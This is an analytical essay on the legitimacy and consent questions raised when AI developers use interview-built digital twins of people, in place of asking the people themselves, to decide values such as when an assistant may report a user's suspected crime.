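# Legitimacy and consent when a digital twin speaks for a person in decisions about AI values

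## What an interview-built twin is and where its answers could enter decisions about AI values

A digital twin of a person is a language model set up with data about that person, called the source person, so that it answers new questions as they might. The idea comes from engineering, where companies have for decades stress-tested digital replicas of jet engines and power grids. An interview-built twin is based mainly on the transcript of a long interview with the source person.

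Researchers build such twins to study attitudes and behavior, but companies that train AI assistants could also use them when deciding which values an assistant should follow. Some companies have asked members of the public for their views on this. A company that already has long interviews with a thousand people could put its next question to their twins instead of to the people themselves.

### How the Stanford project builds a twin

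*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. In this Stanford University project, researchers made twins of 1,052 American adults. A survey firm recruited the participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant gave consent and then talked aloud for about two hours with an interviewer they knew was an AI.

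The interviewer worked through 99 scripted questions. The researchers took the script, slightly shortened, from the American Voices Project, an earlier study of life in the United States, to avoid tailoring the interview to the tests they had planned for the twins. It begins with the participant's life story and moves on to narrower topics such as race or experiences of arrest. Software read each question aloud and transcribed the reply. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then either moved on to the next scripted question or wrote a follow-up, within a time limit the researchers had set for each question. Someone who mentioned loving nature as a child in New Hampshire might get a question about particular trails, while someone who said she was a dentist would get no follow-up. The model received running notes on the participant and only the latest 5,000 characters of transcript. On average, the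 interviewer asked about 82 follow-up questions and the participant spoke 6,491 words, though some people said far more than others.

An interview-built twin consists of an interview transcript and an instruction to a language model. The researchers put the transcript in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and tell the model to answer each question "exactly as this person would", using only what it can infer about the person. The prompt also includes up to four survey questions with their answer options, and the model picks one option for each. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and interviews that participants gave in the summer of 2024. Every participant's twin uses the same model with a different transcript. A new version of the model may give different answers from the same transcript.

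Park and colleagues identified two ways a model can get the answer to a survey question from a person's life story. Sometimes the participant has mentioned the answer in passing, and the model retrieves it. Sometimes the model has to infer it. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For the rest, the model had little information about the individual and presumably relied on what it had learned about people in general.

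### Twins made from labels and models trained on answers

A cheaper and more common method skips the interview and puts only a few demographic labels in the prompt. In the Stanford study, these were age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Two people with the same five labels get the same twin, even if their lives have been very different. Interview-built twins were more accurate, matching 69.4% of their source persons' answers to a standard social survey, compared with 60.4% for the label-based twins.

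The term "digital twin" also covers models of whole groups. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that gathers public input on AI, tests twins of this kind. A model receives a group's profile, such as young urban women in the United States, and the group's answers to earlier questions. It then has to predict what percentage of the group will choose each answer to a new question. Because such a twin doesn't represent any particular person, nobody can object that it misrepresented them personally.

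Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions being tested, then tested it on other participants. It predicted survey answers somewhat better than any of the prompted twins. But this method requires existing answers to the question, and a developer has none to train on when a question about AI behavior has not yet been put to the public. A model fine-tuned on older questions might still do well on the new one, though the researchers caution that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data. The prompted, interview-built twin is therefore the obvious candidate for predicting how individuals would answer new questions.

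### How the public has had a say in AI values so far

For now the developers write the values themselves. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long document on the character and conduct it wants from them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers for contributing to *Claude's Constitution*. On its web page for the document, Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, objects that a team in San Francisco has chosen the values of a system that operates in dozens of countries. The public seems to share some of this unease. In Anthropic's own survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

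AI developers have sought public input on their models' values. In a 2023 experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for large-group deliberation. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those that found agreement in both of the opinion groups Polis had identified, and reworded them as principles in a constitution, which they used to train a small research model. About half of the concepts and values in this constitution overlapped with those in one written by Anthropic's employees, and the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

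OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of writing rules. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to between 5 and 20 sensitive requests and explained their rankings. Researchers, and separately a reasoning model, turned the disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some and set others aside. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. In a January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published the criteria that participants had written for good and bad replies and tested them with 982 people, 685 of them from the original group. Language models had written the candidate replies, some by simulating different points of view, but people did the ranking. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI wrote that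 it was investing in public feedback mechanisms like this one.

The Collective Intelligence Project runs the broadest of these exercises, the Global Dialogues. Six rounds in 2025 drew more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries, according to the project's *Democracy and AI*. Its *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, on how to share the wealth that AI creates. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2026 Industry-Wide Forum, which has AI companies as partners, members of the public deliberate about AI agents.

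As of October 2026, there is no known case of Anthropic, OpenAI or the Collective Intelligence Project counting a twin's answer in place of a participant's, though a company could query twins internally without disclosing it. The Collective Intelligence Project treats twins as something to evaluate. It planned to make tests of how faithfully models represent people a standard part of its model evaluations in 2026, because it expects such systems to begin acting on people's behalf.

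The nearest working example, Habermolt, comes from outside the AI companies. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, July 2026) describes it as a public platform where an AI agent interviews its owner, joins online deliberations on the owner's behalf and ranks proposed consensus statements against those of other agents. Owners can later correct what their agent said. People whose twins were built from a one-off interview can't do this unless someone adds that option.

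### Why a developer would want twins

Asking people takes time, and each person can answer only so many questions. Hitzig and colleagues published a collection covering 986 requests, and no participant saw more than 20 of them. Having all of the roughly 1,000 participants judge every request would have required nearly a million rankings. OpenAI conceded that its more careful method, in which a researcher reads all the participants' views together and drafts changes, will not work well as the number of people grows. Citizens' assemblies, in which a sample of the public meets to work through an issue, are slower still, and Low and Duys point out that they can seat only a few dozen people at a time.

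Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first set of surveys, and $30 for repeating the surveys two weeks later. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people as finishing the first stage and 1,052 as finishing the second, so these payments came to about $119,000 before bonuses and the firm's fee. That is a small sum for a large AI company. Twins are attractive because the company pays for the interviews once and can then ask as many questions as it likes, paying only to run the model. Park and colleagues recommend long interviews mainly when the simulation will serve many purposes.

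The argument from scarcity has limits, however, because the AI interviewer that makes twins cheap to build also makes it cheaper to ask real people. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews with Claude users in 70 languages, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reported that the company gathered all 80,508 of them in seven days. The participants were users of one product who chose to take part, so they are not a sample of the public. Still, a developer's claim that there was no time to ask anyone is harder to justify now than it was in 2023.

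### The reporting case

In a hypothetical case, a company offers an AI assistant that millions of people use at home and at work. A year ago, it interviewed 1,000 adults by the Stanford method about their lives, their work, and their hopes and fears about AI, and kept the transcripts. The assistant has since gained access to users' email and files, and the company's staff now face a question that was not in the interview script: may the assistant report a user's suspected serious crime to an outside authority, such as the police or a regulator?

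The question came up in a test. The manager of a care home asked the assistant to tidy up medication records, and the records suggested that someone had changed the doses after a resident died. The staff have drafted three rules. A strict rule forbids the assistant from ever contacting an outside authority. A danger-to-life rule allows contact only when someone's life is in immediate danger. A broad rule allows the assistant to report any serious crime for which it has strong evidence. The next release is three weeks away, and one employee suggests putting the three drafts to the 1,000 twins, which would take an afternoon.

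Suppose 610 twins choose the danger-to-life rule, 250 the strict rule and 140 the broad one. Among the 250 is the twin of a bus driver who told the interviewer that the police once arrested her brother on a neighbor's false report. Nobody has asked her about AI systems and the police. The twin's answer is a reasonable guess from her story, but she might choose differently after thinking about the care home for ten minutes. The rule will also apply far beyond the people interviewed, to millions of users, to people whom a report might protect, and to people whom the assistant reports by mistake.

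### Legitimacy, consent and the roles of an answer

Whether the company may rely on that tally depends partly on legitimacy, which is whether the people affected by a decision process should accept its result. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it. People may accept the result of a rigged vote, for example, because they don't know it was rigged. OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a key goal of its collective alignment work, and worried that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough of it because people find such parts harder to interpret. The same concern could apply to twins, which would automate the participants as well.

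Consent is narrower than legitimacy. A person consents by knowingly and freely permitting something that would otherwise wrong them or not bind them, as a patient does when agreeing to an operation. One person's consent does not cover anyone else, and a process can be legitimate without consent. For example, a new speed limit binds drivers who voted against the council that set it.

The company could use the twins' answers in any of three ways. As a forecast, an answer is only evidence of what the source person would say. The company can act on, check or disregard the resulting estimate that about 610 of its interviewees would choose the danger-to-life rule. As a proxy voice, an answer counts as the source person's own contribution to the decision, so the bus driver has in effect voted for the strict rule. As consent, an answer counts as the source person's permission. If an interviewee uses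 the assistant and his twin chose the danger-to-life rule, he would count as having agreed that the assistant may report him under it.

The wording of the prompt does not settle whether an answer serves as an estimate, a vote or a permission. The Stanford prompt has an instruction before the transcript to answer as the person would, and another after it to "predict how this person answered". The model returns only the text of one answer option, with no label for its role.

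## Deciding whether a twin's answer counts as a forecast, a voice or consent

In the reporting case, whether the twins' 1,000 answers count as a forecast, a voice or consent depends on how the company uses the tally and on what the source persons have done, above all whether they agreed to let a twin speak for them. Better models will produce better forecasts, but philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether accuracy, however high, could make the answers more than forecasts.

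### Why a correct prediction is not a vote

Suppose each twin gave exactly the answer its source person would give if asked today. The company would then know how a vote would turn out, but the bus driver would still not have voted. She might have refused to take part, put the question off until she had read about it, or let a friend talk her out of her first reaction. Her twin might predict which of these she would do, but she would not have done it. Similarly, an election office that could predict every ballot without error would still have no right to cancel the election and announce the prediction, and voters on the winning side would have as much reason to complain as the losers.

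In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) blame part of the confusion on the word "twin". Two white billiard balls are the same in that they share their properties, but they are still two balls. A model can at most be the same as a person in this looser sense, yet calling it a twin encourages people to treat it as the person. Engineers don't confuse a computer model of a turbine with the turbine. A more accurate model resembles the person more closely, but its output is still not something the person did.

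The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument about contracts in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. Rawls had defended his principles of justice as the ones people would agree to if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it cannot bind anyone the way a real agreement does. He imagined an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value, and who learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle a buyer to the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

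Dworkin did see a use for imagined agreements. In another of his examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he expects to win. The first player might say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before we started." He is pointing out that throwing in the hand is fair and that only someone about to win would deny it, but this doesn't mean the second player made a promise.

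The company could use its tally in the same way, as a sign that the danger-to-life rule is reasonable. The sign would be weak because 390 of the 1,000 twins chose a different rule, whereas everyone in the poker example would have agreed beforehand. The company would still have to explain why the rule is good.

### Consent as a power that belongs to one person

Many philosophers describe consent as a normative power, an ability to change other people's rights and duties by choosing to do so. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote in 1996 that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. A guest and an intruder may sit in the same chair and eat the same food, but the host invited only the guest. A neighbor who knows the host's tastes perfectly can predict whom he would invite, but she cannot issue the invitation. If she could, the host would lose control over who comes into his house, which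 he cares about even when she guesses right.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent has to be an outward act. Hurd thinks it is a state of mind, which a person can have without telling anyone. This view could help the company if the bus driver had already decided whether an AI assistant may report people to the police, because a good prediction can be evidence of what someone is thinking. But she has never considered the question, so the twin's answer is at best an estimate of a decision she has yet to make.

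The company may not need consent for its rule. A nurse who finds falsified medication records may report them without the suspect's permission, and the company could argue that its assistant is in a similar position. In that case it should defend the danger-to-life rule with reasons, such as protecting other residents. If the assistant needs a user's permission, for example to open his email and pass on the contents, the company can ask him when he next uses the product, and an answer from a twin built from his interview can't replace his own.

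### Authorization and accountability

Voting differs from consent in that people often let somebody else vote for them. A shareholder who cannot attend a meeting sends a proxy, and citizens elect legislators. So the bus driver may have had a voice through a representative, even though she did not cast the vote herself.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined what makes one person the representative of another. Some theories require authorization, meaning that people gave the representative the right to act for them beforehand, while others require accountability, meaning that the representative has to answer to them afterwards. Pitkin found both incomplete because neither covers how a representative should behave while in the role. She thought that a representative should also act in people's interests and respond to what they want. Authorization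 and accountability are still useful tests because an outsider can check them.

Pitkin also discussed representation by resemblance, as when a portrait represents its sitter or a sample represents a population. An interview-built twin may do very well by that standard, but in the reporting case it does badly by the others. Nothing in the case so far suggests that the bus driver agreed to let a model vote for her. She also cannot hold anyone accountable, because she does not know that the company has counted an answer in her name. A politician who misjudges the voters may lose her seat, but a twin faces no such penalty, so only the people who chose the model, the prompt and the question can answer for the result. Accountability would require the company to name someone responsible, show the bus driver the answer and give her a way to object.

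Political theorists also distinguish delegates from trustees. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes a delegate as a mouthpiece who tries to act as the constituents would, and a trustee as someone who uses their own judgment about what is good for the constituents. The Stanford prompt instructs the twin to answer exactly as the person would, which is a delegate's role. Human delegates who meet an unexpected question can usually go back and ask for instructions, but a twin built from a finished interview has to answer from what it already has.

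### The case for letting a twin speak

Defenders of AI proxies can reply that people often bind themselves to decisions they never see. A woman going abroad might give her brother a power of attorney, which authorizes him to act for her. If he sells her car, the sale binds her even if she never heard the price or met the buyer. Standing instructions to a bank work similarly, and a few European protest parties have let members delegate their votes to one another. In each case, one act covers many later decisions. If the bus driver had told the company that her twin could answer questions about AI on her behalf until the end of next year, it would be odd to insist that its answers could never count as hers.

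This argument succeeds, but only because the sister gave her brother the mandate. He can bind her even if he misjudges the price she would have accepted, whereas a friend who knows that price to the dollar but has no power of attorney cannot sell the car. Accuracy matters when people decide whether to give or withdraw a mandate. In its work on evaluating twins, the Collective Intelligence Project treats knowing that a model represents one's interests faithfully as a prerequisite for letting it negotiate on one's behalf. A person who knows this must still authorize the model to negotiate.

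The law also usually requires an attorney to act in the interest of the person who appointed them. The developer running the bus driver's twin would have its own interests in the answer, since a broad reporting rule might expose it to lawsuits and a strict one might expose it to scandal. This is like letting the buyer of the car act as the seller's attorney. Some choices are also too personal to hand over, so an attorney generally cannot make a will for someone or vote for them in a public election.

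A mandate could in principle cover consent as well, since attorneys can sign contracts for the people they represent. The person would then consent by giving the mandate, and only to what they understood when they gave it. A user who signed a form allowing his twin to accept any terms about reporting him to the police would be agreeing to those terms with little idea of what they might be.

### Proposals for AI proxies in politics

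The most developed arguments for AI proxies concern elections and legislation. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders' book *Rewiring Democracy*, starts from the weakness of existing representation: citizens send their representatives a few coarse signals at elections and then rely on them to work out the details. An AI proxy that had learned a voter's views could supply far more detail. It would ask her about a ballot question only when her past behavior didn't clearly indicate a position. Ballots could then contain hundreds of items with more options than yes and no. In the most speculative version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on legislation in an assembly.

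Long ballots are a real burden on voters. California's November 2024 ballot had 10 statewide propositions along with races for judges, school boards and water districts, and the official voter guide was 128 pages long, according to *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. Many voters guess or leave the lower part of the ballot blank.

The physicist César Hidalgo had proposed something similar, which he calls augmented democracy, in a 2018 talk. Each citizen would train a personal software agent, and the agents would negotiate with one another to write and approve laws, which would reduce or even replace the role of politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy, because voters would no longer have to accept a party's whole bundle of policies to get the ones they want. *One Person, One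 Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, so that a country could return to direct democracy.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had chosen between randomly paired proposals, drawn from 67 policies in the programs of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models generally did better than a rule which assumed that people on the left always prefer Lula's proposals and people on the right Bolsonaro's. This supports the claim that a personal model can capture views that a party label misses. But the predictions were more accurate for people who described themselves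 as younger, liberal and more educated. A vote by proxy would therefore have recorded the wrong choice more often for older, conservative and less educated citizens.

These proposals support the company less than they first appear to. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo describe an ensemble of agents, "each controlled by its own human". Schneier and Sanders propose that voters authorize their proxies, correct them and decide how often the proxies should check back with them. They also warn that the scheme would fail if a proxy were biased towards the views of the corporation that built it. In the reporting case, the developer conducted the interviews, holds the transcripts and writes the questions, while the bus driver controls nothing. Habermolt would be a closer match to these proposals, because owners can correct what their agents said.

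### People who would otherwise have no say

AI proxies may also help people who cannot take part themselves and might otherwise have no influence at all. A developer that invites the public to an evening discussion will hear little from night-shift workers or people caring for a relative. Schneier and Sanders note that participation is often lower among less affluent people, and that equal access to a proxy could lower the barriers.

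*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) examines whether artificial delegates could correct for voters' absence in communities that vote repeatedly, for example on local budgets. Some voting rules compensate groups that lost earlier rounds, but these rules work less well when voters miss rounds. The paper proposes delegates that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that outcomes with these delegates resembled those under full turnout.

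The voting rule also affects how much a wrong guess about someone's vote can distort the result. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) used more than 50,000 AI voting personas to stand in for abstaining voters in 363 scenarios of participatory budgeting and national elections. Inaccurate estimates of their votes could distort results much more under ordinary majority voting than under the fairer methods it tested.

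Both studies test whether the tally matches what it would have been if everyone had voted. That is a good standard for a forecast but an incomplete one for a proxy voice, because errors can cancel out. Suppose 100 twins choose the strict rule when their source persons would have chosen the danger-to-life rule, and 100 others make the opposite error. The totals stay the same, so the forecast is no less accurate, but the company has misreported the choices of 200 people.

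Some people also abstain on purpose. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* lists low trust in the process among the reasons for abstaining. An interviewee who thinks the company has no right to set reporting rules might refuse to answer its question, and a twin that picked one of the three drafts would turn her refusal into participation. The argument from absence is therefore strongest for people who want a say, cannot take part, and have asked for a proxy.

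Defenders also reply that elected representatives, like twins, guess what people think. A legislator may never have met a bus driver whose brother was arrested on a false report, whereas her twin has thousands of words from her and might well predict her answer better. But legislators hold office because people voted for them, including many whose views they guess badly, and they can lose it at the next election.

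### What politicians and deliberation add

Representatives also do more than pass on preferences, a central point in Lechterman's criticism of Hidalgo's proposal in *The Perfect Politician*. Politicians negotiate compromises, find experts and make judgments about questions most citizens have no time to study. Because they compete for votes, they are at least in principle accountable to all their constituents equally. Lechterman accepts that personal bots might make policy more responsive and reduce some inequalities, but he sees a high risk of poor decisions and new inequalities.

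The care home case shows that a system for adding up answers can miss gaps in the rules. It is unclear whether the danger-to-life rule applies there, since one resident is already dead and nobody knows whether others are at risk. Someone has to notice the gap and redraft the rule. A person in the discussion might ask why the assistant could not first alert the home's owner, an option in none of the three drafts. The twins, as the company used them, could only choose among those drafts.

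Lechterman also argues that the proposal neglects deliberation. Many democratic theorists hold that people develop and test their preferences by exchanging reasons in public, to separate considered views from prejudices and mistakes. On this view, deliberation is supposed to change minds, but the twin's answer comes from an interview held before anyone had discussed the question. In a real discussion, a nurse might persuade the bus driver that silence can lead to deaths, and the bus driver might persuade the nurse that police sometimes act on false reports.

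The company could have the twins argue with one another and record their answers afterwards. That would simulate a change of mind, but the bus driver would have heard none of the arguments. If her twin switched from the strict rule to the danger-to-life rule, the company would be counting her in favor of a rule that nobody had persuaded her to accept.

Another version of the objection is about how participation affects the participants. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* contrasts gathering citizens' preferences with forming citizens, and cites Alexis de Tocqueville's defense of juries. Tocqueville thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to err on the law, but he valued them because jurors learned to take responsibility for their decisions. Schneier and Sanders concede much of this. They worry that people who leave politics to their proxies could lose the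 ability to form convictions, or start believing the AI's version of their own preferences. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* warns of more direct votes and less deliberation, leading eventually to a crisis of legitimacy.

These objections apply to many methods besides twins. The people who ranked replies for OpenAI did so alone, and ordinary opinion surveys involve no deliberation either, though respondents do at least think about the question, if only briefly, before answering. The deliberative objection therefore gives the company no reason to avoid using twins as forecasts, but it does rule out presenting their tally as the public's considered judgment.

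Lechterman's last concern is about agency. People might reasonably feel alienated from a world shaped by policies that did not come from their own actions, even if those policies served them well. He raises this against rule by an AI that follows its own judgment, which is more extreme than tallying twins' answers, and he is unsure how much weight the concern should have. Part of it applies to twins too, since an interviewee could learn that the company adopted exactly the rule she would have chosen and still feel, correctly, that she played no part in choosing it.

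### The comparison with patients who cannot be asked

Medicine has a precedent for acting on predicted wishes. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only about two-thirds of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar patients. A later proposal, which Annoni and colleagues discuss, would personalize the predictor by inferring a particular patient's wishes from their digital footprint.

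The case for letting doctors rely on such predictions in matters of life and death depends on necessity. The patient cannot answer, a decision has to be made soon, and every available method is a guess. A company setting a policy about AI is in a different position, because it can reach most of its interviewees and ask them. With three weeks until the release, asking 1,000 people to read about the care home and choose among three rules would be a modest task.

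Even in a hospital, a prediction can serve only as a forecast. A relative can compare the predictor's estimate with what she knows about her brother and then decide on his treatment, so a person is accountable for the choice. An error by the predictor also mainly harms the patient whose wishes it was meant to serve, whereas a rule based on twins' mistaken answers applies to millions of people who never gave an interview.

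Advance planning, in which people say what they want while they still can, is a closer medical parallel. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes workshops in which participants trained an AI agent to act as their proxy in decisions about future care. A person who trains such an agent knows what it is for and helps shape it. The company could similarly ask interviewees now whether their twins may answer for them if they die, fall ill or become impossible to reach, and let those who can still answer do so themselves.

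### Whether people accept decisions made this way

Whether people see a twin's answer as legitimate is an empirical question, separate from whether it is legitimate, which the argument so far has addressed. The relevant experiments cover work policy, public administration, deliberation and economic games. None concerns AI values, and none counts an interview-built twin's answer as a vote.

In the experiment closest to the reporting case, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026, *AI and Collective Decisions*) recruited 181 people in the United States. Some gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI interviewer adapted from the Stanford one. A language model then predicted from the transcripts how strongly each interviewee supported three proposals, including a $30 federal minimum wage. All 181 people voted on the proposals themselves. Some also saw a chart that placed interviewees by their predicted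 support, and could listen to recordings of them explaining their experiences. Interviewees who disagreed with their placement could say so. The predictions matched people's initial stances 82% of the time on average.

Giving an interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, and they said they had learned more. It had no significant effect on most other measures, including trust in the process. People who saw the chart and recordings reported greater trust and a better understanding of the decision, each by more than 0.7 standard deviations. This suggests that being interviewed is not enough to make people trust a decision, and that seeing how others reached their views helps more. In follow-up interviews, participants were comfortable with AI collecting and summarizing opinions but did not want it to make final decisions. One participant feared the AI would change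 their words.

The same experiment shows why perceived legitimacy is a poor substitute for actual legitimacy. The researchers wanted to know how people react to losing, so they arranged for every participant to lose. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a selection of interviewees who mostly opposed it and were told that the proposal had failed, while opponents saw the reverse. The chart increased trust in a result that the researchers had fixed in advance. A company could also increase trust with a persuasive display of its twins' answers, whether or not it had any right to count them.

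Other experiments suggest that people mind being replaced by AI more than being assisted by it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, in which participants saw public decisions as less legitimate when AI made them. The drop in legitimacy was smaller when AI supported human decision-makers. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, though the AI was a moderator and not a participant. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a British survey experiment with about 1,200 people, in which AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. A developer that advertised its twins as a faster way to consult the public might also raise trust while making people feel less in control.

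*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a game in which participants let artificial agents play for them, and most said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves. Unequal winnings may explain some of this preference, so it is not clear evidence that people generally dislike proxies.

In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in democratic life. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, but only 8.4% wanted another human to do so, which suggests that much of the resistance is to giving up the decision at all. About half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. More would let an AI represent their arguments (26.6%) or attend a meeting in their place (9.5%) than would let it decide for them. Two-thirds said that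 AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. The participants were mostly under 35 and came from an online panel, so the percentages do not describe the world's population. The survey also did not describe a twin that repeats its source person's own views, which some respondents might have found more acceptable.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a similar result for everyday tasks. In a survey of 289 American adults with experience of AI, many were willing to let an agent do most of the work but wanted to keep oversight or the final say. Together, these findings give the company little reason to expect that interviewees would welcome twins voting for them without their being consulted. The company could ask them whether they would, but if it wants to claim their support, it would do better to ask them for a mandate.

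### Choosing the role before seeing the answers

Before it runs the twins, the company should decide whether their answers will count as a forecast, a voice or consent. Otherwise it can present results it likes as the voice of the public and dismiss results it dislikes as a rough forecast. If it announces the decision in advance, outsiders will also know which standard to apply.

In the reporting case, without any mandates, the 1,000 answers can only be forecasts. The company could still use them to find out which rule needs the most explanation, or to learn that people with experience of false arrest may object to all reporting, and then ask such people directly. The table sets out what each role requires and what the company could then say in public.

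| Role of the answer | Conditions | What the decision-maker may claim in public |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Permission to use the interviews for this purpose; evidence that the twins are accurate on this kind of question; a published margin of error | "We estimate that about 61% of our interviewees would choose the danger-to-life rule." It may not say that they chose it or that the public supports it. |
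| Proxy voice | Everything a forecast needs, with accuracy shown for individuals as well as totals; a mandate from each source person that covers the subject and has not expired; a way for that person to see, correct and withdraw the answer; a named person or body that answers for errors | "These people authorized their twins to answer for them, and this is how the answers came out." It may not say that they voted in person or that they deliberated. |
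| Consent | The person's own informed and free permission, given directly or in a mandate that clearly covers this kind of permission; a real chance to refuse | "These users have agreed that the assistant may report them under this rule." The claim covers only those users, and a twin's answer without such a mandate cannot support it. |

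## Obtaining consent and settling the person's rights over the twin

A twin's answer can count as its source person's voice only if that person has given it a mandate to speak for them. Even using the twin just to forecast the person's answers requires permission to use their interview. Most people who give a long interview sign a single form at the start, before anyone knows all the ways the transcript might be used. In the reporting case, the developer's 1,000 interviewees signed their forms a year ago, when its assistant could not yet read anyone's email. What the company may do with their twins now depends on those forms and any new consent it obtains.

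### Four separate permissions

The company needs up to four permissions from the bus driver: to interview her, to build a twin from the interview, to query the twin, and to count the twin's answers in a decision. She could reasonably grant some of these and refuse others. She might enjoy telling her life story but dislike the idea of a machine that answers as she would. She might allow questions about bus fares but not about the police. She might let researchers ask her twin anything, provided nobody treats the answers as hers.

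No technical barrier separates these steps. An employee with the transcript can build a twin by pasting it into a prompt and get an answer seconds later. Only rules prevent a life-story interview from being used to cast a vote, so the consent form has to cover each step explicitly.

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) recommends "layered consent" for high-risk systems that model a person's mind. Organizations would ask for separate consent to collecting data, modeling the person, running simulations, intervening, acting as the person's proxy, sharing with third parties and any secondary use. The aim is to prevent "consent laundering", where an organization uses agreement to one thing as cover for another. In one example, a patient called Diego lets a mental health clinic use his records but may not realize that it will also simulate how he would react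 to having his family involved in his care. If Diego says their involvement would harm him and the model predicts otherwise, his therapist has to choose between the two, although Diego never agreed to have his word weighed against a model's prediction.

When the bus driver lets the company count her twin's answers, she appoints a representative. The other three permissions only let the company use information about her, so it can't infer this one from them, however many queries she has allowed.

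### What the Stanford participants agreed to

The Stanford project provides a real consent procedure for comparison. Park and colleagues described interview data as difficult to anonymize and potentially sensitive in the first version of their study (2024). They worked on the procedure for more than six months with their institutional review board, the university committee that approves research on people.

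The researchers told participants that they would use the data to develop AI models that simulate how participants might behave in particular situations or answer survey questions. Other researchers might get access to the twins and the data, but only for academic purposes. Participants could withdraw at any time, even after finishing the study, and the researchers promised to do their best to honor requests to remove data for 25 years after the study ended.

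In the form, the researchers also warned participants that their personal history or political views might leak as the twins were used, even though software had replaced their names with pseudonyms. They added that future models might infer more from a transcript than the models of 2024 could, and promised to tell participants about significant changes in the models' capabilities that might affect their privacy. This was sensible, since the twins now run on a model that did not exist when participants signed.

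These terms cover the interview, the building of a twin and academic queries. A political scientist could ask the Stanford twins about the three draft reporting rules and publish the results, because the researchers told participants to expect simulated survey answers. A developer could not run the same query to settle the rules for its product, since that is not an academic purpose. It could still read the published article and take the estimate into account, as with any published survey.

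Nobody could treat the results as votes, because the participants agreed to be simulated but not to be represented. The terms list no decisions that a twin may take part in and give participants no way to see their twins' answers. They also limit how long the researchers must honor removal requests but set no date for the twins to stop answering. This suits a research archive, which loses value as people drop out. Under a mandate to represent people, however, the twin of someone who signed in 2024 and then forgot about it could still be voting for them in 2049.

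Suppose the developer in the reporting case copied the Stanford form but replaced "academic purposes" with "research to improve our products". The developer could then argue that the form lets it query the twins for a forecast. An interviewee could object that she took "research" to mean testing new features and did not expect the company to use her life story to decide when to call the police. Either way, the form would not allow the company to count her twin's answer as her vote.

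### Specific, broad and renewable consent

Biobanks have dealt with this problem for decades, because they collect and store people's tissue samples and health data long before anyone knows which studies will use them. Park and colleagues modeled some of their safeguards on genome banks.

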